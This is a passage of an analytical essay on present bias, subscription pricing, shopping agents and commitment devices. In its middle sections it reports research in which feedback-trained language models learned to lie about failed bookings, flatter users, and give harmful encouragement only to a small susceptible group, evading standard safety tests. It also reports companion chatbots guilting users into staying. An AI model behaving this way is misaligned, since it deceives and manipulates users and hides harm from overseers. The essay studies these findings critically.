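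Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because "People use it much more than we expected" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). Gyms, by contrast, profit from members who go less than they expected. OpenAI mispredicted how much subscribers would use the plan, but subscribers may have known how much they would use a plan with no charge per message, and bought it for that reason.

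Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, widen the gap between light and heavy users. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that someone who made full use of the $200 plan could cost OpenAI $14,000, according to TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*. If one subscriber in a hundred did so, the average cost per subscriber would rise by $140, and the company would need many others who used far less than they paid for. Some of them would have overestimated their use, but others would gladly pay for the option of using more in a busy month.

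A provider that charges a flat fee also has an interest in how much people use its service. People who never open it may eventually notice the charge and cancel, so the provider benefits if they return often enough to keep paying, preferably for short tasks that cost little to run.

Personal agents that buy things can earn commissions for the companies that run them. Meta released one, Muse, in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within six weeks. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that shopping was its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Most users pay only if they want heavier use or more advanced models, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse eventually to earn more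 per user than Meta's existing apps.

The software developer Manton Reece welcomed the plan as a break with advertising, which he blames for making social networks addictive. In *Muse's mission*, Reece (2026) also quotes Alexandr Wang, who works on Muse at Meta, on the wishes it should serve, such as eating better and spending more time with family. Those are long-run preferences, but with a fee on sales, Meta earns money from satisfying them only when they lead to a purchase, and it earns just as much from a jacket bought on impulse. The $200 average doesn't show how common impulse purchases are, because it may consist largely of flights and other things that people had planned to buy.

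OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, began as a paid-only service. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company added it to the cheaper Plus plan in December 2026, citing improved efficiency. Pro subscribers in the United States can also let a dot pay for things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), relaying a CNBC report, says that OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases. That may change. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), and a free version would need another source of money.

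For now, the user sees the items and the total and approves the payment with a fingerprint or a face scan. This guards against theft and an agent's errors, but it wouldn't stop the woman from buying the jacket, because she wants it at that moment. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time. Delegation could help her if the agent followed a budget she wrote on Sunday and refused to buy the jacket, or harm her if it copied her past approvals and bought it.

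### Training on a user's approval

A company's source of revenue doesn't determine how it trains its model. A company funded by subscriptions may still train its assistant on users' ratings, and one funded by advertising may train on experts' judgements of accuracy. Ratings given during a conversation have the same weakness as ratings given at the casino table, because people give them before any later harm occurs.

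Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of what such training can do. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores instead of correct answers.

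They built four settings with about 128,000 opening situations between them:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
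- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the opinion.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with most users rewarding sound advice and a minority still rewarding harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2 per cent, the smallest share they tested, the model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and to give harmful encouragement only to them.

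Even so small a group can affect what a model learns. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and the other two only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone earns two. A model that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100. It can gain the last two approvals without losing any others, so training continues to push it towards them. As with a personalised feed, the users who would object don't see the harmful replies, so they can't protect the others.

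The remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on the same tests, because they didn't include the kind of user that triggered the behaviour.

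Another remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of making them instead. Users may never find out that nothing was wrong with the trip they gave up, whereas they would eventually notice a missing ticket.

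These results come from conversations of one or two exchanges with simulated people. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to increase the harm much further. The same behaviour appeared in another family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the first. Williams and colleagues argue that the result would matter even if it applied to only a small minority of real users. That seems right, provided real users leave clues as plain as the simulated ones did.

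Susceptibility in this experiment also differs from naivety about one's own preferences. The background descriptions portrayed susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and their defining trait was that they approved of harmful replies. They did not forecast their own behaviour. Someone who knows that she will ask for encouragement to drink on Friday, and that she will like getting it, is susceptible but not naive. The gym member who overestimates how often she will go is naive about herself, but she may be independent-minded and very hard to fool about other things.

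Williams and colleagues separately list short-sightedness as one reason users may approve of replies that harm them later. This is closer to present bias, but short-sighted people can still predict that they will be short-sighted. A test of naivety would need simulated users who first state a plan, such as stopping after ten minutes, and then choose minute by minute whether to continue. Researchers could then check whether a model trained on those choices treats users who unexpectedly break their plans differently from users who foresaw that they would.

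The experiment does establish the third premise of the argument about recommenders, that training can produce replies that widen the gap between a person's momentary approval and their interests. Training produced such replies without anyone asking for them and without any advertising or commission.

### What happens after a goodbye

People talking to a chatbot sometimes say that they have had enough, which people watching a feed rarely do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg" ("got to go"). They found these in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with two newer companion chatbots. The share was over half in the longest conversations.

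When users say goodbye to a chatbot, they state a plan to leave while they are still tempted to stay. Before that, the company can't tell from the log whether they want another message or are failing to stop, which is also the problem with judging a feed by viewing time. After the goodbye, the company knows that they have decided to leave. If the chatbot's reply draws them back, either they have changed their mind or they have not carried out their plan. The company also knows exactly when to try to draw them back.

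De Freitas and colleagues tested how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people classified the app's reply. One app, Flourish, never tried to keep the user from leaving. The other five used emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4 per cent, with rates from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. (The paper's abstract gives 43 per cent, which does not match the paper's counts.) In about a third of the manipulative replies, the app complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

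Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so their developers have reason to want longer visits. The audit does not show whether the developers designed these replies. On some of the apps the public creates the characters, and a clingy character may simply talk the way such characters do in fiction. Exploitation, as defined earlier, doesn't depend on whether the developers designed the replies.

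To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the main one, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built for the study, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges on an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

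| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
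| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

De Freitas and colleagues emphasise an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which comes from the first column and from a single tactic. People have to send a message to hear the "one more thing", so the wording itself produces some of that increase. Time is a better measure, and it rose about sixfold, but only from 16 seconds to 98. If the tactic worked once a day for a year, it would take up about eight hours, and curiosity would probably fade long before then.

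The message counts also give a rough value for moreishness, p. In the model of the feed, a person who has had enough sees p/(1 − p) further items on average. If every message after the goodbye was unwanted, 0.23 messages implies a p of 0.19, and 3.6 implies 0.78.

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite. In the statistical analysis, curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, anger explained some of the extra messages after all five kinds of manipulative reply, and enjoyment explained none of them. This is fairly good evidence that most people had not happily changed their minds about leaving.

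The experiment is weaker evidence that people mispredict how long they will stay. Nobody asked the participants beforehand how long they would take to leave, and someone who knows that companion chatbots plead with departing users might still think the conversation worth an extra minute. The participants had also first used the chatbot that day and were paid to take part. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, but neither is much like a year of daily use.

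The last two columns of the table offer evidence on whether reputation restrains the apps. Holding the user back and claiming to need them provoked strong intentions to leave and complain. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and had no significant effect on either intention. If stated intentions predict behaviour, customers punish the tactics they recognise, and a firm can still use the most effective one. But the intentions may not predict behaviour, since people were judging a fictional app from a single exchange.

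Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with both a commercial and a stated social purpose), and it sold no premium extras at the time. Any of these differences from other companion apps might explain its behaviour.

### Assistants that know better than their users

The knowledge that lets a system prolong a conversation could also help the user stick to a plan. An assistant with access to a person's calendar, email and bank records could count the gym visits she misremembers. It could tell her how seldom she has been going, and that paying by the visit would save her £16 a month.

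An assistant could help people cancel even if it made no forecast. The subscriber with the 40p-a-day service and a β of 0.9 put off a £4 nuisance because cancelling the next day felt like £3.96. If an assistant finds the right page and fills in the form, leaving her with a nuisance worth £3.50, waiting until tomorrow feels like 0.9 × £3.90, or £3.51. That is slightly more than the £3.50 she faces now, so she cancels today. Removing an eighth of the nuisance is enough to end a delay that might have lasted months.

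Agents can already do this kind of work. Casey Newton of the newsletter *Platformer* had a dot answer his bookkeeper's questions and help complete an insurance form by finding his lease and searching city websites. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, says a dot will notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It also says a dot will spot a price cut on a television bought a few weeks earlier and, once the user approves, ask the shop for a refund.

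These are a company's descriptions of its product, with no evidence of how much anyone has saved. They also concern customers' failure to watch prices, which is a different problem from misjudging their own behaviour. A trial could test whether an assistant protects people from such misjudgments by giving some people one that reviews their subscriptions or warns them about purchases. It would then compare what people with and without the assistant paid for but didn't use, or later regretted buying.

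Such a service may be hard to sell. A fully naive subscriber would pay almost nothing in advance for help with cancelling, because she expects to cancel on time by herself. She might still get the help as part of an assistant she bought for other reasons. How the provider makes money then affects what it has reason to offer. If it takes 5 per cent of each sale, it earns £2 when the gym member buys the £40 membership, £1.20 when she buys three single visits, and nothing when she stays at home. It also earns more by moving someone to a cheaper internet contract than by cancelling a film service she has stopped watching.

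A provider that earns its money from subscriptions has no such reason to favour the gym. It loses no money by cancelling the customer's film service, and doing so can give her a reason to keep paying for the assistant. Its interests conflict with hers when she has stopped using the assistant but is still paying for it.

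## Whether commitment devices protect people who do not foresee needing them

Commitment devices let people restrict or penalise their own later choices. A fully naive person sees no need for one. A partially naive person sees some need for a penalty, but she bases its size on a mistaken forecast of her future preferences.

### A penalty that is too small

Suppose a woman can set aside £100 this month for a roof repair that will be worth £130 to her next month. Her β is 0.5, so when she has the money, the repair feels worth only £65, and she spends the £100. An immediate penalty of just over £35 for not saving would change her mind. A sophisticated person would choose that penalty, save the money and never have to pay it.

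Now suppose she believes her β is 0.7. She predicts that the repair will feel worth £91, which is £9 less than the money, so she signs a contract with a £10 penalty. When the time comes, saving feels like a loss of £35, so she pays the £10 instead. Without the contract, she still wouldn't have saved, but she would have kept the £10.

A better forecast can make her loss larger. If she believes her β is 0.51, she chooses a penalty of about £34, which is still too small to make her save, so she loses it. If she believes her β is above 0.77, she expects to save without help, so she signs nothing and pays no penalty.

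*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) analyses this kind of choice and adds the risk of an emergency. Suppose there is an even chance that an emergency will use up the £100 and leave the woman owing the penalty as well. A sophisticated person would then have an even chance of gaining £30 from the repair or losing £35, so she would refuse the contract. The woman with the £10 penalty thinks she has an even chance of gaining £30 or losing £10, so she signs. The contract therefore attracts the woman even though it would help only the sophisticated person, who refuses it.

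A bank could set a minimum penalty, but it would have to be high enough to make people save. Leaving emergencies aside, a minimum of £20 would double the woman's loss, while £40 would make her save.

### Savings plans in the Philippines

John tested these ideas with a rural bank in the Philippines and 913 people from low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, nearly all of them women who managed their household's budget. Each expected a large expense, such as school fees. Marketers helped them draw up a savings plan and offered them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it, about $2.40. They then offered a randomly chosen half another account that made the plan binding. Clients had to make a fixed deposit every week or two, and anyone who fell three deposits behind paid a penalty, which went to charity. Clients chose the size of the penalty, but it had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos, depending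 on how much they planned to save.

Of the 423 people who received this offer, 114 opened the account. On average, the offer raised savings at the bank by 429 pesos, compared with savings of 27 pesos in a group that received no offer. Only 51 clients completed their plans. The other 63, or 55 per cent, defaulted and paid penalties of roughly a day's wage, and 31 of them lost everything they had paid in. The bank didn't keep the penalties, so it did not exploit these clients in the sense used here, but a mistaken forecast may have cost them as much as if it had.

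Four in five clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well, because 31 per cent of clients made no deposit after the first, whereas the emergencies people reported would have kept only about 3 per cent from depositing in any week.

To see whether the clients had misjudged themselves, John used their answers to survey questions from before the offer. John classed people as present-biased if they demanded more money to wait a month from today than to wait a month at a later date. John also used their answers about how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant meals over two years, and how many they would be tempted to use in the first year. Among present-biased people, those who reported more temptation were less likely to open the account, less likely to open it and then default, and more likely to choose a high penalty if they did open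 it. This matches the model's prediction if reporting temptation is a sign of sophistication.

The evidence for that explanation is suggestive, since the survey classed only about 14 of the 63 defaulters as present-biased. Default was also more common among clients who had less say over their household's budget. Some may have found out only after signing that their families objected to the weekly deposits, in which case they mispredicted other people's reactions rather than their own preferences. When the bank offered clients another round, 71 per cent of the defaulters declined, compared with 35 per cent of those who had finished. Many defaulters had apparently learned that the account didn't suit them, but only after it had cost them money.

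A quarter of the sample could instead choose an account that blocked withdrawals until a set date or until they had saved a set amount. Of these people, 42 per cent accepted, compared with 27 per cent for the binding plan. But the account put no pressure on them to keep saving, and 79 per cent of those who opened it never made another deposit. Those who had chosen a date got their money back on that date, but those who had chosen an amount could not withdraw even their opening deposit until they reached it.

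John also reviewed earlier experiments to see how often people who make a commitment follow through on it. The table gives some of the results.

| Commitment | Took it up | Followed through, of those who took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on losing weight | Study covered takers only | 20% |
| Savings lost on failing a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| Visits to a doctor paid for in advance | About 14% | 34% |
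| Promise to save a tax refund | 37% | 43% |
| Money staked on never going 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% |
| Payments that depended on being sober | 32–49% | 63% |
| Lower pay for missing a data-entry target | 36% | 97% |

John points out that someone who misses a target hasn't necessarily been harmed by the commitment. A person who fails a nicotine test after six months may still have smoked less. The data-entry workers succeeded far more often than the others, and John notes that their employer had set a large penalty while they had chosen modest targets. When people choose their own penalty, the choice depends on the forecast they are most likely to get wrong.

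### What a deadline costs

Even people who know their own weakness rarely buy commitment devices. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) calculates what such a person would gain from one. The calculation is relevant to Laibson's later question of why employers and colleges don't advertise the discipline they provide.

In Laibson's main example, someone with a β of 0.7 has to do a task that takes about an hour. The effort costs her between $0 and $40, depending on how busy she is that day, and each day of delay costs $5. She can bind herself to do it tomorrow or leave the day open. If she binds herself, she has to do it however busy she is, at an average cost of $20.

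If she leaves the choice open, she will do the task on the first day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. Her total cost, including the cost of delay, will average about $16. Without present bias, she would do the task on the first day when the effort cost less than $20, and the total would average $15. Procrastination therefore costs her about $1, while the deadline that would prevent it costs her $5 in lost flexibility, so she is better off without the deadline.

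Deadlines become more attractive when delay is more expensive. If each day of delay costs $15, leaving the choice open costs her about $21.30, so a deadline saves $1.30. That is less than the $5 that Laibson suggests as a rough price for the trouble of setting up a contract. A partially naive person who believes her β is 0.85 would expect a deadline to save only 4 cents, although it would save her about $1.70. A fully naive person would expect the deadline to leave her worse off.

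Refusing to commit is poor evidence that someone is naive, since a person who predicts her own behaviour perfectly may also refuse. Laibson's example involves a single task that a person can do on any day, and the trade-off could differ for a temptation that returns every evening. He concludes that people may still want commitment devices that are free or nearly free.

### Committing to go more, and to go less

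Some people accept commitments even when these cost money, and researchers have often taken this as a sign of self-knowledge. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested that interpretation in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered members either a guaranteed $80 or $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. People without a self-control problem have no reason to choose the conditional payment, but 49 per cent of members chose it. The share was 64 per cent when the target was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16.

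Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent chose these contracts over the certain payment. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, and wanting help with self-control can't explain both choices.

Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth, and that some simply tend to accept offers. Even uncommon mistakes can have a large effect. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and one person in ten makes the wrong choice, 14 per cent will sign, most of them by mistake.

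The gym members had some insight into themselves. Carrera and colleagues compared what members would pay for a per-visit reward with what they expected to earn from it, as Acland and Levy had done with their coupons. On average, members' valuations implied that each extra visit was worth $1.78 to them beyond the money. Acland and Levy's Berkeley volunteers had shown no such premium. But members who showed more of this insight were hardly more likely to choose the $80 contracts.

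Carrera and colleagues then tried to increase members' self-knowledge. Showing members their past attendance had little effect on their forecasts. An improved version, which also told them that members of this gym tended to overestimate their future visits, lowered their forecasts. The researchers estimate that it raised the share of their own present bias that members foresaw from 30 to 49 per cent. It also made members less likely to choose the contracts to visit more often.

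Their estimates help explain why refusing may have been sensible. The 12-visit contract raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among members randomly assigned to it. With an estimated β of 0.55 and a long-run benefit of $9.66 per visit, each visit that present bias would otherwise have prevented is worth at most about $4.40, net of the effort. The 3.5 extra visits are therefore worth at most about $15, so anyone with more than a one in five chance of missing the target and losing $80 is better off without the contract. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the 12-visit contract lost an average of $18.69 by the long-run criterion. They find that a modest payment for every visit would raise attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

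### Limits on a phone

People can limit their use of an app without staking any money. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested such limits in an experiment on digital addiction with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. The participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded what they used and for how long. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

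A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit for the current day. Although participants were not paid to set limits, 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use and still had them in the final weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits cut average use of the six types of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. The effect weakened only slightly over time.

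Participants required an average of $4.20 to give up the limits for three weeks. That is clear evidence that some of them wanted the restriction, but it is less than 60 cents for each hour the limits kept them off the apps. It is also less than Laibson's $5 for the trouble of setting up a contract, so few people might have used a version that was awkward to install.

In the same experiment, a separately chosen quarter of participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks, up to $150. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during those weeks, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The lasting reduction suggests that using the apps is habit-forming.

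Participants predicted this lasting effect well but hardly acted on it. They learned about the payments three weeks before these began, and cutting down early would have made it easier to earn them. Yet their early reduction was only 12 per cent of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits when deciding how much to use an app. People can therefore forecast a habit correctly and still largely ignore it when deciding what to do.

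Participants who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent. They did so in every survey, even though they had just been shown their recent use and could earn money for accurate predictions. Their error was much smaller than that of the Berkeley gym volunteers, who overestimated their visits at least twofold. Most of these phone users seem to have known roughly how they would behave.

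Allcott and colleagues' model attributes 31 per cent of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes a day that the limits saved because, in the model, giving in to temptation also strengthens the habit and so increases later use. The calculation assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. If they removed only part of it, 48 minutes is an underestimate. The calculation also relies on simplifying assumptions about demand and habits, and on data from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic.

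The experiment did more than make the limits available. The survey asked participants how much they would ideally use their phones, then what limit they would like on each app, and then encouraged them to enter those figures. Allcott and colleagues expect that the effect would have been smaller without this guidance. Android phones and iPhones already come with tools for limiting screen time, but only about 5 per cent of those who completed the first survey said they were already using an app to limit their phone use. (The researchers excluded these people from the experiment.)

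This guidance could matter most for naive people. A fully naive person who means to spend half an hour a day on Instagram will not look for a limit, because she expects to stop by herself. But if someone asks her to set one, she has no reason to refuse, since she doesn't expect to reach it. The limit can then protect her even though she doesn't think she needs it. This would not work with the £10 penalty or the $80 contract, because she would have to risk money.

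### How strict a limit should be

A limit on app use helps a user only if it holds when she reaches it, but a limit that always holds will sometimes stop her from doing something important. Suppose that on nine evenings out of ten, another half-hour on an app gives her 4 units of pleasure and takes away 6 through tiredness the next day. With a β of 0.5, she counts the tiredness as only 3, so she carries on, although she loses 2 by her long-run preference. On the tenth evening, a friend needs her, and being able to use the app is worth 20.

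The table shows how three designs would change her wellbeing over ten evenings, assuming that on ordinary evenings a short wait is enough to make her give up, and that when the friend needs her the wait lowers her wellbeing by 3.

| Design | Nine ordinary evenings | The urgent evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit she cannot override | +18 | −20 | −2 |
| A limit she can override at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
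| A limit she can override after a wait | +18 | −3 | +15 |

The wait helps because it delays the pleasure as well as the tiredness. When she asks for more time, both are in the future, so she counts the pleasure as 2 and the tiredness as 3, and goes to bed. The friend's problem is still important enough for her to wait.

This works only if twenty minutes from now already feels like the future to her. She may also ask for extra time just in case, expecting to be asleep before it starts, but still be holding the phone when the app unlocks. The wait has then only postponed the temptation. A naive person is more likely to make this mistake because she expects to resist.

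Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants who reached a limit either to wait 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes for more time, or to get no more time that day. The 22-minute reduction is an average over all these groups, so it doesn't show how long a wait needs to be. About 4 per cent of participants turned the limits off permanently.

*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) compares tools already on the market. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss a limit with a tap, whereas Freedom, a program that blocks websites, has no override. It cites research showing that stricter tools generally reduce use more but can frustrate people into abandoning them. Users of another tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult restrictions and drift towards easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones. That sounds a lot like naivety, though people may also have learned that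 the difficult restrictions got in the way of things they needed to do.

A time limit also counts every minute on an app the same. When Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, 37 per cent of the changes people wanted involved spending less time on it, while 51 per cent involved watching more of one kind of video or less of another. The researchers therefore built SwitchTube, a YouTube viewing app with two modes. Explore opens with recommendations and plays the next video automatically. Focus opens with a search box, hides recommendations unless the user turns them on, and stops when a video ends.

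Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used the app for three weeks. They spent one week with each mode, then a week in which they could switch freely between the two. The table gives median time and median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Explore | Focus | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
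| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People spent more time in Focus than in Explore and rated it more highly, which is another reason not to judge a design by viewing time alone. Many searched for something in Focus, then turned on recommendations once they had found it. They could switch freely, so the app didn't bind them to anything. The app may have helped because Focus kept tempting videos off the screen when people opened it, leaving less to resist.

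The comparison probably favours the two versions with a Focus mode. Lukoff and colleagues made Explore deliberately distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search. Its recommendations were not personalised, so they may have been less tempting than YouTube's own. Everyone could switch in the last week, when they knew the app best. The study also didn't measure how long people spent on YouTube itself. Still, it suggests that people who don't expect to be tempted can benefit from a screen with fewer temptations, if they have a reason to start there.

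### A morning instruction and an evening request

An AI assistant could enforce rules that no timer can, because it can consider what a person asks for and why. Suppose a woman tells her assistant at breakfast not to order her a takeaway that evening, even if she asks for one. If she asks at nine o'clock, the assistant has to follow either the earlier instruction or the later one, much as the Russian nobleman's wife had to choose between her husband's younger and older selves.

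The later request may not have the better claim, even though by evening she knows everything she knew at breakfast and more. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* answers a similar objection, based on later knowledge, to people binding themselves to a decision to end a relationship. It argues that someone with more information doesn't necessarily judge better, since recent feelings may carry too much weight, and weakness of will is the problem the person was trying to guard against.

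That answers the claim that the later self is always right, but the earlier self isn't always right either. If the woman is just as hungry as she expected to be when she gave the instruction, the long-run criterion favours refusing. If her train was four hours late and there is no food in the house, the instruction rested on a false assumption about the evening, and she would have made an exception had she known. Unlike a timer, an assistant with access to her calendar and travel bookings may be able to check this.

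Her values may also have changed. Suppose she gave up meat in January and told the assistant never to order it, but by June she no longer objects to eating it. Her circumstances are the same, but refusing her request would hold her to a principle she has abandoned. To tell this apart from temptation, the assistant could ask whether she also wants to lift the rule for next week. Present bias would not affect her preference about next week, because nothing next week is immediate. She is probably giving in to temptation if she wants meat tonight but would keep the rule for all other nights, and she has probably changed her mind if she would drop the rule altogether.

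The test can fail because hunger can distort what people think they will want next week, as it did for the office workers choosing snacks. Phone Dashboard's rule that changes take effect the next day would partly solve this. The woman could cancel the ban at any time, effective the next day, so if her values had really changed, she would have to wait only one evening. An expiry date on each instruction would also stop a rule from outlasting her reasons for it. Wrongly refusing some requests, such as for medicine or a taxi home from a dangerous situation, could do so much harm that the assistant should follow her later instruction regardless of what she said at breakfast.

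An assistant's refusal may also be too weak to work. Suppose the takeaway gives her pleasure worth 10 and later harm worth 14, but in the evening that harm feels like only 7. If the assistant refuses, she can order it herself, which is an inconvenience worth 2. She still comes out 1 ahead by her evening judgement, so she orders it, and the refusal only adds 2 to her loss. If the inconvenience were worth 4, she would go without. John describes the same problem with not buying beer on the weekly shop, which may lead to a trip to the corner shop in the middle of a favourite programme.

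A provider that profits from engagement may prefer a weak limit to either a strong one or none. In the earlier feed example with a moreishness of 0.9, a user wants five items but watches fourteen, so a visit is worth −4 to her. If she foresees this, she stays away. Suppose the platform offers to remind her to stop once she has seen what she wanted, but includes a button to ignore the reminder. If she is partially naive and thinks the reminder will work, she expects the visit to be worth 5, so she comes back, presses the button and watches fourteen items.

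| User | No limit | A limit that holds | A limit that is easy to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees overuse but trusts the reminder | 0 items | 5 items | 14 items |
| Foresees no overuse | 14 items | 5 items | 14 items |

The platform gains from any limit the first user trusts, but it gains most from one that fails. For the second user, only a limit that holds makes any difference, and the platform loses nine views from it. The weak limit works like the bait in Eliaz and Spiegler's contracts, because the user comes for an outcome that the platform doesn't expect her to choose. A sophisticated user would not fall for it, since she would know she was going to press the button. As with other A/B tests, the platform needn't intend this. If it keeps whichever reminder brings the most viewing time, it will tend to end up with one that people trust in advance and ignore when it appears.

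## Protection that does not depend on the user's foresight

Commitment devices mostly help people who know they need one and choose it well. A default setting, a recommender trained on something other than engagement, or a law can also protect people who see no need for protection, but these measures affect everyone else who uses the service.

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test for them, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A measure should greatly help people who make errors and cost other people little or nothing. They express this as

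pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

where p is the share of people who err, B is the gain to each of them, C is the cost to each of the others, I is the cost of carrying out the measure, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

Suppose a video service turns on a daily time limit for everyone. One user in ten watches more than she means to and gains £20 a year from the limit. The others each spend a minute switching it off, which costs them 20p. For every 100 users, the limit brings gains of £200 and costs the others £18, so it does more good than harm unless running it and the lost profit come to more than £182.

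The formula counts profits, so exploitation that only moves money does not change its total. If a rule stopped the gym from earning £16 a month from its member's mistake, her £16 gain would cancel out the gym's £16 loss. Anyone who objects to the transfer itself has to give the gym's £16 less weight than hers.

Present bias also calls for distinguishing two kinds of people who don't err. Sophisticated people foresee their own present bias and may still welcome help, while consistent people have no present bias (β = 1) and need none.

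### Ranking by value instead of temptation

A recommender could protect naive users without asking them to do anything if it could distinguish what they value from what merely tempts them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item two scores for each user: enrichment, u, which is the value she gets from the item, and temptation, v, which is its immediate appeal. She chooses the item with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment. When she rates an item afterwards, she uses the same formula with a higher λ, because rating involves more reflection than choosing.

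That difference lets the method separate u from v. Suppose λ is 0.25 when she chooses and 0.75 when she rates, which are typical values in Anwar and colleagues' simulations. If her choices imply a score of 7 for a cat video and her rating implies 5, then only u = 4 and v = 8 fit both. If λ were the same each time, her ratings would give no information beyond her choices. A real system wouldn't know λ either, so the method estimates it together with u and v, using many people's choices and ratings.

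The right recommendation then depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anwar and colleagues give the examples of someone who might gamble online and a student who ought to be revising for an exam. In the table, gambling scores 0 for enrichment and 7 for temptation, which gives it a choice score of 5.25. Revision scores 9 and 3, for a choice score of 4.5.

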